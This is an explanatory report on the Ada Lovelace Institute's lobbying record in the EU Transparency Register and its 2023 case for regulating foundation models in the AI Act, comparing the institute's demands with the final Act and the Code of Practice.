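# The Ada Lovelace Institute in Brussels: its EU Transparency Register record and its 2023 case for regulating foundation models in the AI Act

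## The institute and the negotiations it tried to influence

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research institute in London and Brussels that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. While the European Union was writing its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the institute published proposals for the law and pressed EU negotiators to adopt them. It is listed in the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence EU law-making.

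The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. The institute's *Our funders* page names eight organisations that collaborated in the founding: the British Academy, the Royal Society, the Royal Statistical Society, the Alan Turing Institute, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the funders Luminate and the Wellcome Trust, and techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry. The institute has elsewhere dated its beginning to 2019. Both dates can be right, because when the Nuffield Foundation announced the project, with £5 million in funding over five years, it had not yet appointed a chair and hoped to have the institute fully running by the end of 2018.

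For its first years the institute worked mostly on British questions. In December 2021, in *Three proposals to strengthen the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, it announced that it now had a base in Brussels, citing the AI Act's global significance. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, advised it on the Act. During the 2023 negotiations Connor Dunlop, its European Public Policy Lead, represented it in Brussels and ran its work with EU policymakers. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*, he called the period around the last round of talks "all consuming" and said that the institute's wider research had become a lower priority during that time.

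### Foundation models and a law about products

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University popularised the term in 2021, according to the institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023). One example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which Duolingo used to build language-learning role-play exercises and Microsoft used to build a search assistant. The institute contrasts foundation models with a bank's model that predicts which loan applicants will default but could not also chat with the bank's customers.

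"General-purpose AI", or GPAI, means roughly the same as "foundation model", and the institute used the two terms almost interchangeably. EU drafters sometimes distinguished them. In a Council text from the autumn of 2023, "foundation model" meant the underlying model, such as GPT-4, and "general-purpose AI" meant a system built on that model, with a user interface, such as ChatGPT. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for what participants in the 2023 debate called foundation models.

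The European Commission, the EU's executive, based its proposal for the Act on the risks of particular uses. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It listed others as high-risk, including credit scoring and some police uses, and required the companies supplying those systems to meet "essential requirements". Chatbots and deepfakes counted as limited risk and carried only transparency duties. Most AI systems fell into the lowest tier, with few or no new obligations.

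A system's "intended purpose" determines its tier, and the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) states that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Commission borrowed this idea from product safety law. It works well for a microwave oven or a toy, because the maker knows what the product is for and can check it before selling it. It fits software less well, because one system can have very different uses. *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022) gave the example of a pattern-recognition system that could tell types of bread and pastry apart and could also identify cancerous cells. The institute wanted the law to look at a system's "reasonably foreseeable purpose" instead, so that a provider could not determine the tier simply by naming the harmless use.

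With a foundation model the difficulty is much worse, because the developer releases it without any one purpose. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) noted in *The value chain of general-purpose AI* that more than 600 apps on the market, with over 100 intended purposes between them, already ran on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Under the Commission's scheme, nobody can tell whether GPT-3 is high-risk until somebody builds, for example, a recruitment tool on it, and by then a second company is involved, and perhaps a third. The institute had described the likely result in its December 2021 post. The developer can say that it could not foresee the use, while the company that deployed the system can see the harm but may have neither the legal nor the practical means to correct it.

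### How the EU negotiated the Act

The Commission proposes EU laws. To pass one, the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both adopt the same text. They usually agree on it in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between representatives of the two institutions and the Commission. The EU treaties never mention trilogues, but Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 such meetings in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term.

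The Parliament's rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, leads its negotiating team, which includes "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments. Everyone works from a "four-column" document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise wording as it develops. Staff meet separately on technical points, and the politicians handle the contested ones. The Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what the negotiators discuss. Once the negotiators reach a deal, the Parliament and the Council must each formally approve it. Members of the Parliament can still propose amendments at that stage, but Del Monte explains that passing one would force a new negotiation with the Council.

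Outsiders can therefore usually read the opening positions but cannot follow the compromise text as it changes. An organisation that wants to influence a trilogue does best to tell the negotiators which EU institution's wording to keep, as the institute mostly did in its 2023 advice.

The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, did not mention foundation models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how the Council then added general-purpose AI under successive presidencies. Slovenia inserted an article that left general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered. France proposed some duties for general-purpose AI systems that might be put to a high-risk use, and the Czech presidency proposed the full set of high-risk duties for such systems. The Council adopted its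 position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 4c of that position exempted providers who excluded high-risk uses in their instructions.

The Parliament was still drafting its text, so its members had time to react. In May 2023 two of its committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, for a text with "tailor-made regimes" for general-purpose AI and for foundation models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. The first trilogue took place the same evening. The Parliament's text included Article 28b, which placed duties on every provider of a foundation model.

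After a trilogue on 24 October, the Parliament and the Council seemed close to agreeing on a tiered scheme, with the heaviest duties on the most powerful models. The near-agreement collapsed on 9 November, when opposition to any regulation of foundation models emerged at a meeting of a Council working group. France, Germany and Italy now wanted a code of conduct instead. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers, softened the duties and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

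The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. After 22 hours, the negotiators had agreed in principle on foundation models but not on police uses of AI, according to Baccini's *22 hours not enough* (2023). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the overall political agreement to 9 December. According to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, the two sides settled the final open points only in principle and left the drafting for later, contrary to normal EU practice. The exact wording of the clauses on foundation models was not available until the new year.

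Formal approval took up the first half of 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) lists a vote by the member states' ambassadors on 2 February, one by the two lead committees on 13 February and the Parliament's final vote on 13 March. The Council approved the Act on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. A further law, which the Council approved in June 2026, postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI inside other products.

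### What the institute published on the Act

After the December 2021 post, the institute commissioned an expert opinion from Edwards, which appeared in early 2022. Its main publications on the Act and on foundation models from then until the end of the trilogues were these:

- 31 March 2022: *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI*, with 18 recommendations for changes to the Commission's text.
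- 10 February 2023: *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, on how a developer's way of releasing a model determines who controls it afterwards (the three authors, Dunlop among them, wrote in their own names).
- 29 June 2023: Brown (2023), *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer on which company should answer for which risk, largely with British regulation in view.
- 17 July 2023: *What is a foundation model?*, an explainer on terminology.
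- September or October 2023: *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the institute's briefing for the trilogues.

In 2023 the institute also published papers on risk assessment, on civil society's role in setting technical standards, and on how governments can monitor AI development.

The trilogue briefing is dated October 2023 on its cover but is described as a September 2023 briefing in its opening paragraph, and its footnotes cite web pages that the institute consulted as late as 5 September. Most likely the institute finished the text in September and released it the following month. Either date falls after the Parliament had adopted Article 28b and before the November dispute. The institute was writing for negotiators who still expected to regulate foundation models and were arguing about how.

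The briefing has five areas of focus:

1. Central regulatory capacity. The institute backed the Parliament's plan for an EU AI Office that would monitor the technology and coordinate cases across borders. It wanted the office to have funding on a par with regulators of civil aviation or nuclear power, partly from a compulsory fee on large developers. (It cited the European Medicines Agency, which gets 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates.)
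2. Responsible development and distribution of foundation models. Here the institute asked for Article 28b in full and for further duties on top of it.
3. An "ecosystem of inspection" over the whole life of an AI system. Vetted outside researchers would get access to test models, with legal protection if they acted in good faith, and a new EU Benchmarking Institute would develop ways to measure safety.
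4. A risk-based approach that can keep up with the technology. The institute opposed new "filters" that would let developers and deployers judge for themselves that a system on the high-risk list posed no serious risk. It also wanted a way to add whole new categories to that list, where the proposal allowed only new subcategories.
5. Protection and representation for "affected persons", such as a student whose final grade depends on an AI system. They would gain rights to complain, to go to court and to get an explanation of a decision. Deployers would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before putting a system to use, and a standing citizens' panel would advise the AI Office.

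All five recommendations under the first heading endorse measures the Parliament had already proposed. The recommendations that went further than any of the three institutions had offered are mainly in the second area, which accounts for nine of the 25 recommendations in the briefing's summary.

That is a marked change from 2022. The institute says on its *Ada in Europe* page that it first called for rules on foundation models early that year, but the 18 recommendations only partly support this. None of their headings mentions general-purpose AI. The third, on foreseeable purpose, comes closest; there the institute referred readers to Edwards's paper and promised more work on the subject. Its stated priorities at the time were recognising affected persons and creating a system of remedies for them. The trilogue briefing a year and a half later still included both demands, in fifth place.

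## What the Transparency Register shows, and what it leaves out

A research institute can belong in the Transparency Register even if it doesn't consider itself a lobbyist. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, which sets the register's rules, defines an interest representative as any person, organisation or informal group that tries to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions. The activities it covers include meeting officials, answering consultations, writing position papers, and "commissioning and carrying out research" for that purpose. The institute's trilogue briefing and Dunlop's job both fit this description. The IAPP's speaker biography, *Connor Dunlop*, describes him as leading the institute's "influencing and engagement strategy" on AI regulation in Europe.

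Registration is voluntary, but the EU institutions deny some kinds of access to unregistered organisations. According to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered interest representatives, and the Parliament requires registration for long-term access passes and for speaking at committees' public hearings. Members of the Parliament can still meet unregistered lobbyists, which Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* lists among the system's "severe loopholes". In 2025, 4,112 organisations joined the register, largely because the Commission and the Parliament had tightened their conditions. For most of the previous decade, the yearly figure was in the hundreds, so the 2023 register probably missed much of the lobbying on the AI Act.

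An entry gives the organisation's goals, the EU laws it is trying to influence, the number of people working on them, its memberships and its finances. The registrant supplies nearly all of this. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a set of training slides, names two exceptions, Parliament access badges and Commission meetings, and warns that some of the rest is "unreliable or implausible". The register's staff screen new applications and can ask for evidence. They can remove a registrant that breaks the code of conduct and bar it from returning for up to two years, but the 2021 agreement does not let them impose fines.

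Web searches for "Ada Lovelace Institute" and "Nuffield Foundation" do not turn up the institute's entry. Readers have to search the register itself for the institute's registration number and date, category, declared budget and funders, staff numbers, fields of interest, EU files and Commission meetings. The current entry gives finances only for the latest closed financial year. The EU's open data portal keeps organisations' earlier declarations, including those from 2023, and LobbyFacts, a database run by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, has records going back to 2012.

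### Budgets and lobbying costs

The financial part of an entry is easy to misread because the figure reported depends on the kind of registrant. Companies and trade associations estimate their annual spending on trying to influence the EU and report it as a bracket, from "under €10,000" to "€10 million or more". Registrants that do not represent commercial interests instead report their total budget as an exact figure. Under the guidelines, this group normally includes charities, research institutions and think tanks, and the budget they report includes money that has nothing to do with lobbying.

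In the guidelines' example for companies, a firm has 25 employees, and the equivalent of five full-time staff work on influencing the EU. If its office costs are €100,000, it counts €20,000 of them. A charity with the same staff and office costs would report the full €100,000. The gap widens when lobbying is a smaller part of the work. If a research charity has a budget of €2.5 million and one in 25 employees deals with Brussels, it spends roughly €100,000 on influencing the EU, but its entry shows €2.5 million. A company that spends the same amount on lobbying appears in the bracket that starts at €100,000.

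So the institute's budget is not comparable to the €113 million that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* gives for the technology sector's yearly lobbying budgets (up from €97 million two years earlier). Staff numbers are a better basis for comparison, because both kinds of registrant must count only the people who work on influencing the EU and convert their hours into full-time equivalents. A research institute still has to use some judgement, because the same person may write a paper as research and later take it to a parliamentary adviser.

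### Whose budget?

Any budget figure for the institute is also hard to interpret because the Nuffield Foundation's accounts treat the institute as an in-house programme and include its staff in the foundation's payroll. The institute's trilogue briefing carries the foundation's charity number, 206601. The foundation's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026) uses "the Foundation" to mean the foundation, the institute and two sister bodies together.

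The register's rules allow an entry for either the foundation or the institute. Branches and subsidiaries under common control are supposed to share a single entry, which would be the foundation's. But any formal or informal group may register regardless of its legal form, so the institute could also register in its own name with its own budget. The choice changes the budget figure about ninefold based on 2024 spending and nearly twelvefold based on 2025 spending, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2024* and *2025 Annual report and financial statements*.

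| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending by the foundation | £29.8m | £33.7m |
| Spending on the institute | £3.23m | £2.87m |
| – from unrestricted funds, mostly the foundation's own | £1.62m | £2.17m |
| – from restricted outside grants | £1.62m | £0.70m |
| Average number of institute staff | 27.7 | 26.4 |

About a quarter of the spending on the institute in each year covers its share of common costs such as offices and computing. Much of the rest pays for British work, such as research on how local councils buy AI systems, and the accounts do not list the cost of the Brussels office separately. Even the smaller of the two possible budgets would therefore greatly overstate what the institute spends on influencing the EU.

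For 2023, the year of the trilogues, the Charity Commission's *The Nuffield Foundation* gives only totals for the whole charity, with £8.5 million in income and £23.1 million in spending. The foundation can spend far more than its income because it draws on an endowment. The register's guidelines define a budget as "annual income and expenditure" but call for one number, so a reader would also need to know whether the foundation had used its income or its spending.

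The Nuffield Foundation's accounts show that restricted grants from outside donors paid for half of the spending on the institute in 2024 and about a quarter in 2025, so the usual description of it as mainly Nuffield-funded needs qualifying. The foundation has committed its own money to the institute until 2029. The accounts' note on income gives only a yearly total for outside grants to the institute (£1.86 million in 2024 and £376,000 in 2025), so it does not show whether the European AI & Society Fund contributed, or how much.

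Which donors a registrant must name also depends on whose budget the entry reports. Non-commercial registrants must identify anyone who gave more than €10,000 if the gift also exceeds 10% of the total budget. Based on 2024 spending, the 10% threshold would be about £320,000 for the institute alone and almost £3 million for the foundation. Outside grants for the institute that year totalled less than the foundation's threshold, so under a foundation-wide entry a donor could have paid for a large part of the institute's work without being named.

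### The meetings that became public

In 2023 the Commission published lobbyists' meetings with only about 400 of its most senior officials: commissioners, members of their private offices and directors-general, who head its departments. During the trilogues, an organisation could therefore talk to the more junior officials who worked on the Act's wording without the conversation appearing in the register. Euronews (2025) reported that in January 2025 the Commission extended disclosure to around 1,500 officials and began publishing minutes.

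The register left out more of the lobbying aimed at the Council. The 2021 agreement lets each government decide whether lobbyists who approach its diplomats in Brussels must register, and it does not cover lobbying in national capitals. Yet opposition from France, Germany and Italy nearly sank the rules on foundation models in November 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory had to use freedom of information requests to the Swedish government to find out what companies were sending to member states. The documents it obtained included a 134-page table from Meta, laid out like the negotiators' four-column document, with Meta's preferred wording in the last column.

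Most of the published meetings were with business. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society, and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their private offices. Members of the Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry and trade associations. Industry's share rose to two-thirds, from 56% in 2019–2022, while civil society's fell from 13% to about 10%.

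For the Parliament, the group used data scraped on 12 October 2023 by Parltrack, a project that collects parliamentary records. The data contained 12,924 meetings for that year. The researchers picked out those whose title or related file mentioned artificial intelligence in any language, then sorted the lobbyists into types using public information. This method misses meetings that members did not declare or listed only as "digital policy" or "introductory discussion". The data also stop eight weeks before the last trilogue began. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but the imbalance it found is too large for a few vaguely labelled meetings to explain.

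The institute is hard to classify in such a count. As a research institute, it seems to belong under "academia/research", but it also presses for particular laws on behalf of the people they affect, as civil society groups do. Applicants can choose only one category on the register's form, and those in doubt should go by what they do, whatever their legal status. The institute can account for at most one of the 97 Commission meetings if it is classed as a research body, and at most 12 if it is classed as a civil society group. Either way, Google had nearly as many high-level meetings on AI as all the civil society groups together.

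### The AI Office as a test of influence

Meetings show that an organisation had access, but not whether it changed anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute has made one claim about its influence that is specific enough to examine. On its *Ada in Europe* page, it writes that it "supported the EU institutions in conceptualising a strengthened 'AI Office'", in place of the "AI Board" in the original proposal.

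The Board proposed in the Commission's 2021 text was essentially a committee of national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, chaired by the Commission. It would advise the Commission and help national authorities apply the law consistently, but it would not supervise companies. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to replace it with an AI Office, an independent EU body with its own legal personality and secretariat.

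The institute's trilogue briefing, in which it requested aviation-scale funding and a fee on developers, appeared at least two months after that vote. The briefing may have helped the Parliament's negotiators defend the idea of the office, but it came too late to be the source of it. If the institute helped conceive the office, it must have done so in conversations or drafts from before June 2023.

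The register is poorly suited to recording that kind of help. A member of the Parliament may list a meeting with the institute, with a date and a subject, but the listing will not show who suggested what. Outsiders cannot find out through freedom of information requests either, because, as Corporate Europe Observatory points out, these do not cover members' meetings. The 2021 agreement also exempts answers to "direct and specific requests" from EU institutions for information or expertise. If a parliamentary adviser telephoned the institute and asked how a central regulator might work, the institute would not have had to declare its answer, even if that answer mattered more than any position paper.

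The outcome only partly matches the request. The Commission set up an AI Office inside its own digital department in January 2024, and the final Act relies on that office to supervise general-purpose AI models. The Act also kept the Board, made up of one representative from each member state. The Parliament thus got a central supervisor, but not an independent one, and the Act imposes no fee on developers to fund it. In the interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Dunlop still called it "an urgent priority" to set the office up and resource it adequately, and still made the comparison with aviation and nuclear regulators.

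The foundation makes a broader claim in its 2024 annual report, which states that the Act included over half of the institute's recommendations and gives the AI Office as an example. The report does not explain which list of recommendations was counted, or how closely the law had to match them. The same passage expands GPAI as "Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence", which is the name of an international body. More importantly, the count measures agreement with the Act, not influence on it. An organisation that endorsed positions the Parliament had already adopted would score well if those positions made it into the final law, even if its briefing had no effect.

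Corporate Europe Observatory's case against the technology companies has a similar weakness. In March 2023, when members of the Parliament proposed duties for general-purpose AI, they registered 67 meetings on AI, the most in any month. The Parliament later moved to a lighter, tiered scheme, and the group concluded that the lobbying "appear[s] to have been successful". The timing fits that conclusion, but members may have changed their minds for other reasons. The group's documents are stronger evidence than its meeting counts. A position paper that Microsoft sent to governments, dated 13 October 2023, responded to a new tier for the most capable models four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering one. This is good evidence that Microsoft knew what was happening in the closed negotiations, but it does not show that the paper changed the text.

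No comparable document is known for the institute and the AI Office. A dated draft from before June 2023, or a negotiator's account of where the idea came from, would make the institute's claim much stronger. The institute demonstrably argued for a powerful office while the negotiators were still deciding what it would be, and it is plausible that its advice helped.

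## The case for legal duties on developers of foundation models

In its trilogue briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that companies should have to prove a foundation model safe before releasing it widely, and that an independent body should check the proof. Its reasoning was as follows:

1. One model serves many uses. No single purpose determines how risky it is, and its capabilities and risks tend to grow as developers train it with more data and computing power.
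2. A model's faults spread to the products that other companies build on it.
3. Regulators know much less about a model than its developer does.
4. Companies assess themselves less rigorously than independent auditors would.
5. The law should therefore treat foundation models like the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers, which US law puts in Class III. The maker of such a device must show that it is safe and effective before selling it.

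To support the second premise, the institute quoted Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Luccioni said that companies' products could "suddenly glitch and break" when OpenAI adjusted the model they were built on. This is good evidence that problems spread quickly, but a check before release would not prevent problems that begin with a later update. Partly for this reason, the institute also wanted monitoring after release.

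The evidence for the fourth premise is weaker than the institute suggested. The two academic works it cited are a review of research on financial auditors' independence and a 2013 study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests, which found that private testing stations passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby. Both works are about outside inspectors paid by the party they inspect, so neither shows that outside inspection works better than self-assessment. They do suggest that an outside check achieves little if companies can choose a lenient inspector. That is a problem for the institute's proposal, because manufacturers in the EU generally choose and pay the bodies that certify their products.

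The comparison with medical devices is also imperfect. A pacemaker has one purpose, so its maker can define success and run a trial. An inspector of foundation models would first need agreed tests, and few existed in 2023. Dunlop told Hendrix (2023), in *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations*, that AI companies constantly complained about the lack of a good science of measurement. The institute wanted its proposed EU Benchmarking Institute to fill this gap, but it was asking negotiators to make certification compulsory before the gap had been filled.

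### Article 28b and the institute's additions

The Parliament's Article 28b applied to every foundation model, including those that developers gave away under open-source licences. Before putting a model on the market, its developer had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the involvement of independent experts, and document any risks that remained;
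- use only training data that it had checked for suitability and bias;
- test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- limit the model's energy use;
- write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers;
- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of models that generate text, images or other content also had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

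The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted all of this, and it also wanted regulators to learn about powerful models earlier. Developers would notify the AI Office or a national regulator when they started a large training run, and would disclose the computing power ("compute") they used and the results of their capability tests. The institute considered compute and test results the best early signs of risk. Regulators and vetted researchers would also get early access to examine models, which leading companies had recently offered the British government.

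The second addition was third-party conformity assessment. Article 28b involved independent experts but left the developer to judge whether it had complied. Under the institute's plan, an accredited body would examine the developer's quality management and technical documentation before release. Its auditors would have full access to the training data and the model's application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model while it stays on the developer's servers. The institute expected certification to help the thousands of companies that build on such models, because they cannot inspect the models themselves.

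Even after a model passed, the institute wanted developers to release it in stages through "structured access", which limits how people can use, modify and copy a model. If serious problems appeared, the developer would have to delay or cancel full release. The institute contrasted this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users while OpenAI still described it as a test version. The early stages would matter even more for a model that anyone could download, because a developer cannot recall copies that people already have.

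After release, developers that offer a model through an API would have to give users an easy way to report serious risks. The developers would then fix the problems they could and notify the regulator of the rest. The institute also wanted both the developer and the companies building on the model to tell end users which foundation model a product relied on.

The institute opposed any blanket exemption for open-source models. Under its proposal, the AI Office could instead grant partial exemptions to models that benefited the public, and could impose extra duties on models that were "uniquely capable or strategically significant".

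### The objections

Google and Microsoft wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that both had lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk purpose. Their position has some merit, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and a company that builds a recruitment tool knows much more about recruitment than the model's developer does.

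Dunlop partly agreed. He told Hendrix that risk "also comes from the area of deployment", and he preferred duties designed for developers to a rule labelling every foundation model high-risk. But a downstream company may have no access to the training data, so it cannot check everything itself. Gaia Marcus, the institute's director, later said in an institute statement that regulators set safety standards for a car engine and do not certify each vehicle model built with it. The EU does approve each type of car as well as regulating its engine, so the comparison is a better argument for duties at both levels.

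In an open letter in June 2023, executives from about 150 companies, including Siemens, Airbus and Renault, warned that the Parliament's text would burden companies with disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They predicted that innovative firms would leave Europe and investors would withdraw. The institute answered in its trilogue briefing that, without duties on the original developers, smaller European firms would carry duties that those developers could meet more easily. It did not estimate what its proposals would cost.

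Marcus gave a more specific answer in 2025. She cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that only around 25 models would face the Act's strictest rules. She also said that complying cost a small fraction of the price of the computing power needed to train any of them. This is a strong defence of the law the EU passed, but a weaker one of the institute's 2023 demands, which would have applied to every foundation model, including those of much smaller developers.

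The objection that came closest to succeeding was that companies could regulate themselves through a code of conduct, as France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha feared that regulation would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors just as they were starting to catch up. Yet the strictest duties in the proposed tiered scheme would have applied mainly to the leading developers, most of them outside Europe. Critics also called the scheme a "regulation within regulation" that departed from the Act's focus on risky uses.

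The institute had already argued against self-regulation in its fourth premise. It also noted that American developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would let outsiders look for vulnerabilities in their systems, and presented this as a reason for the EU to require something similar. A voluntary promise binds only the companies that make it, which weakens the possible objection that companies were doing this without a law.

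Open-source developers objected that they share their models freely, often have little money, and cannot control what people do with a downloaded copy. Some suggested that they should have to comply with only parts of Article 28b. The institute replied that "open" models often serve commercial ends. Google had released its Android operating system as open source to gain control of a platform, and Dunlop said that Meta had "massive commercial interest" in releasing its Llama 2 model. An exemption could also shift the burden of compliance to small companies that adapt an exempt model for their own products.

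This is a good argument against exempting Meta, but it does not show that a group of volunteers could afford an independent audit. The institute answered that the AI Office could exempt such groups later, but they would have faced the same rules as Meta until it did.

### What the final Act adopted

The final Act divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Under Article 53, all providers must keep technical documentation, give information to downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Their providers must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

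| The institute's demand | The final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 28b in full for every foundation model | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; risk reduction only for those with systemic risk | Adopted in part |
| Notice of large training runs, with disclosure of compute and capability tests | Notice for models with systemic risk; records of compute and tests available to the AI Office on request | Adopted in part |
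| Third-party conformity assessment before release | Providers evaluate their own models | Refused |
| Staged release through structured access | No such duty, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Refused |
| A complaint channel run by the developer | Providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office | Adopted in part |
| No blanket open-source exemption | Open-source models escape the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk | Adopted in part |
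| Possible extra duties for the most significant models | A separate tier for models with systemic risk | Adopted |

The notice requirement is fairly close to the institute's proposal. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or once the provider knows that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks will often start before training ends.

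As Kohn and van Neerven describe, the Council presidency's draft of 5 November 2023 included a form of independent assessment through auditing duties for the most powerful models. The final text has no such duties, but the institute still supported it. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, called it "a workable, pragmatic compromise" in a statement from the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) and urged governments and the Parliament to approve it. He warned that blocking or delaying the law would force the EU to start again.

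### Which models count as the most significant

In its briefing, the institute listed several criteria for identifying the most significant models but did not choose among them. The criteria included compute, a user count such as 45 million people (10% of the EU's population), and the number of high-risk systems that rely on the model. Article 51 of the Act uses compute, and presumes that a model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers).

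The briefing defines compute as operations per second, which is the speed of the hardware, while the Act counts the total number of operations. A computing cluster that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second takes 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the Act's threshold. A cluster ten times as fast takes less than 12 days. Both clusters can train the same model, so a threshold based on speed would treat identical models differently.

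The choice of measure also affects which models are covered. OpenAI reported in 2020 that training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a thirtieth of the Act's threshold for training compute. The Act therefore would not presume that GPT-3 poses a systemic risk, although hundreds of apps ran on it. A threshold based on the number of high-risk systems might have included it, depending on how many of those apps had high-risk purposes and where negotiators set the limit, for which the institute suggested no number. With a threshold based on users, regulators would have to decide whether to add up the users of all the apps built on GPT-3 or count only OpenAI's direct customers.

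Suppose a developer is training a new model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model has no users yet, and nobody has built a product on it, so neither of those counts would include it. The Act's compute threshold does, which makes it the better measure for a law meant to deal with risks before release. However, the threshold measures the compute used in training rather than the model's capabilities, so a developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less compute can stay below it.

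The Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission can do so after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and the criteria include the size of the training dataset and the number of registered end users. The criteria do not include the number of high-risk systems built on the model. The Commission can also change the compute threshold, but the Act does not require the yearly review that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted.

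### The Code of Practice and outside testing

The Act sets out the duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act's duties. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of binding law, but the Act combines the two.

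The Code also restores some of the outside scrutiny that the Act left out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Those evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and versions with the fewest safety restrictions. A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. This requirement is still much weaker than the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 proposal, because the developer appoints the evaluators and they have no power to stop a release.

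After the code's third draft appeared in March 2025, some industry bodies called its external risk assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The institute welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from those assessments. But in its response, Marcus said the drafters had considerably diluted the safeguards since the first draft, narrowing the range of risks and apparently weakening protection for whistleblowers. She expected the draft to do more to help companies comply than to raise standards, because it relied largely on what they already did.

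The question of who pays outside evaluators has since come up again. In July 2026 the AI Office showed evaluation experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, calls for evaluators to be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The report gives the office's current views, which may change.

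### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's page *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces an implementing regulation that covers how the Commission appoints independent experts for its own tests. Developers do not choose who carries out these tests, but the Commission decides when to run them, and no model has to pass one before release.

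These powers extend to companies that rejected the Code. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Under a purely voluntary scheme, Meta would have had no duties.

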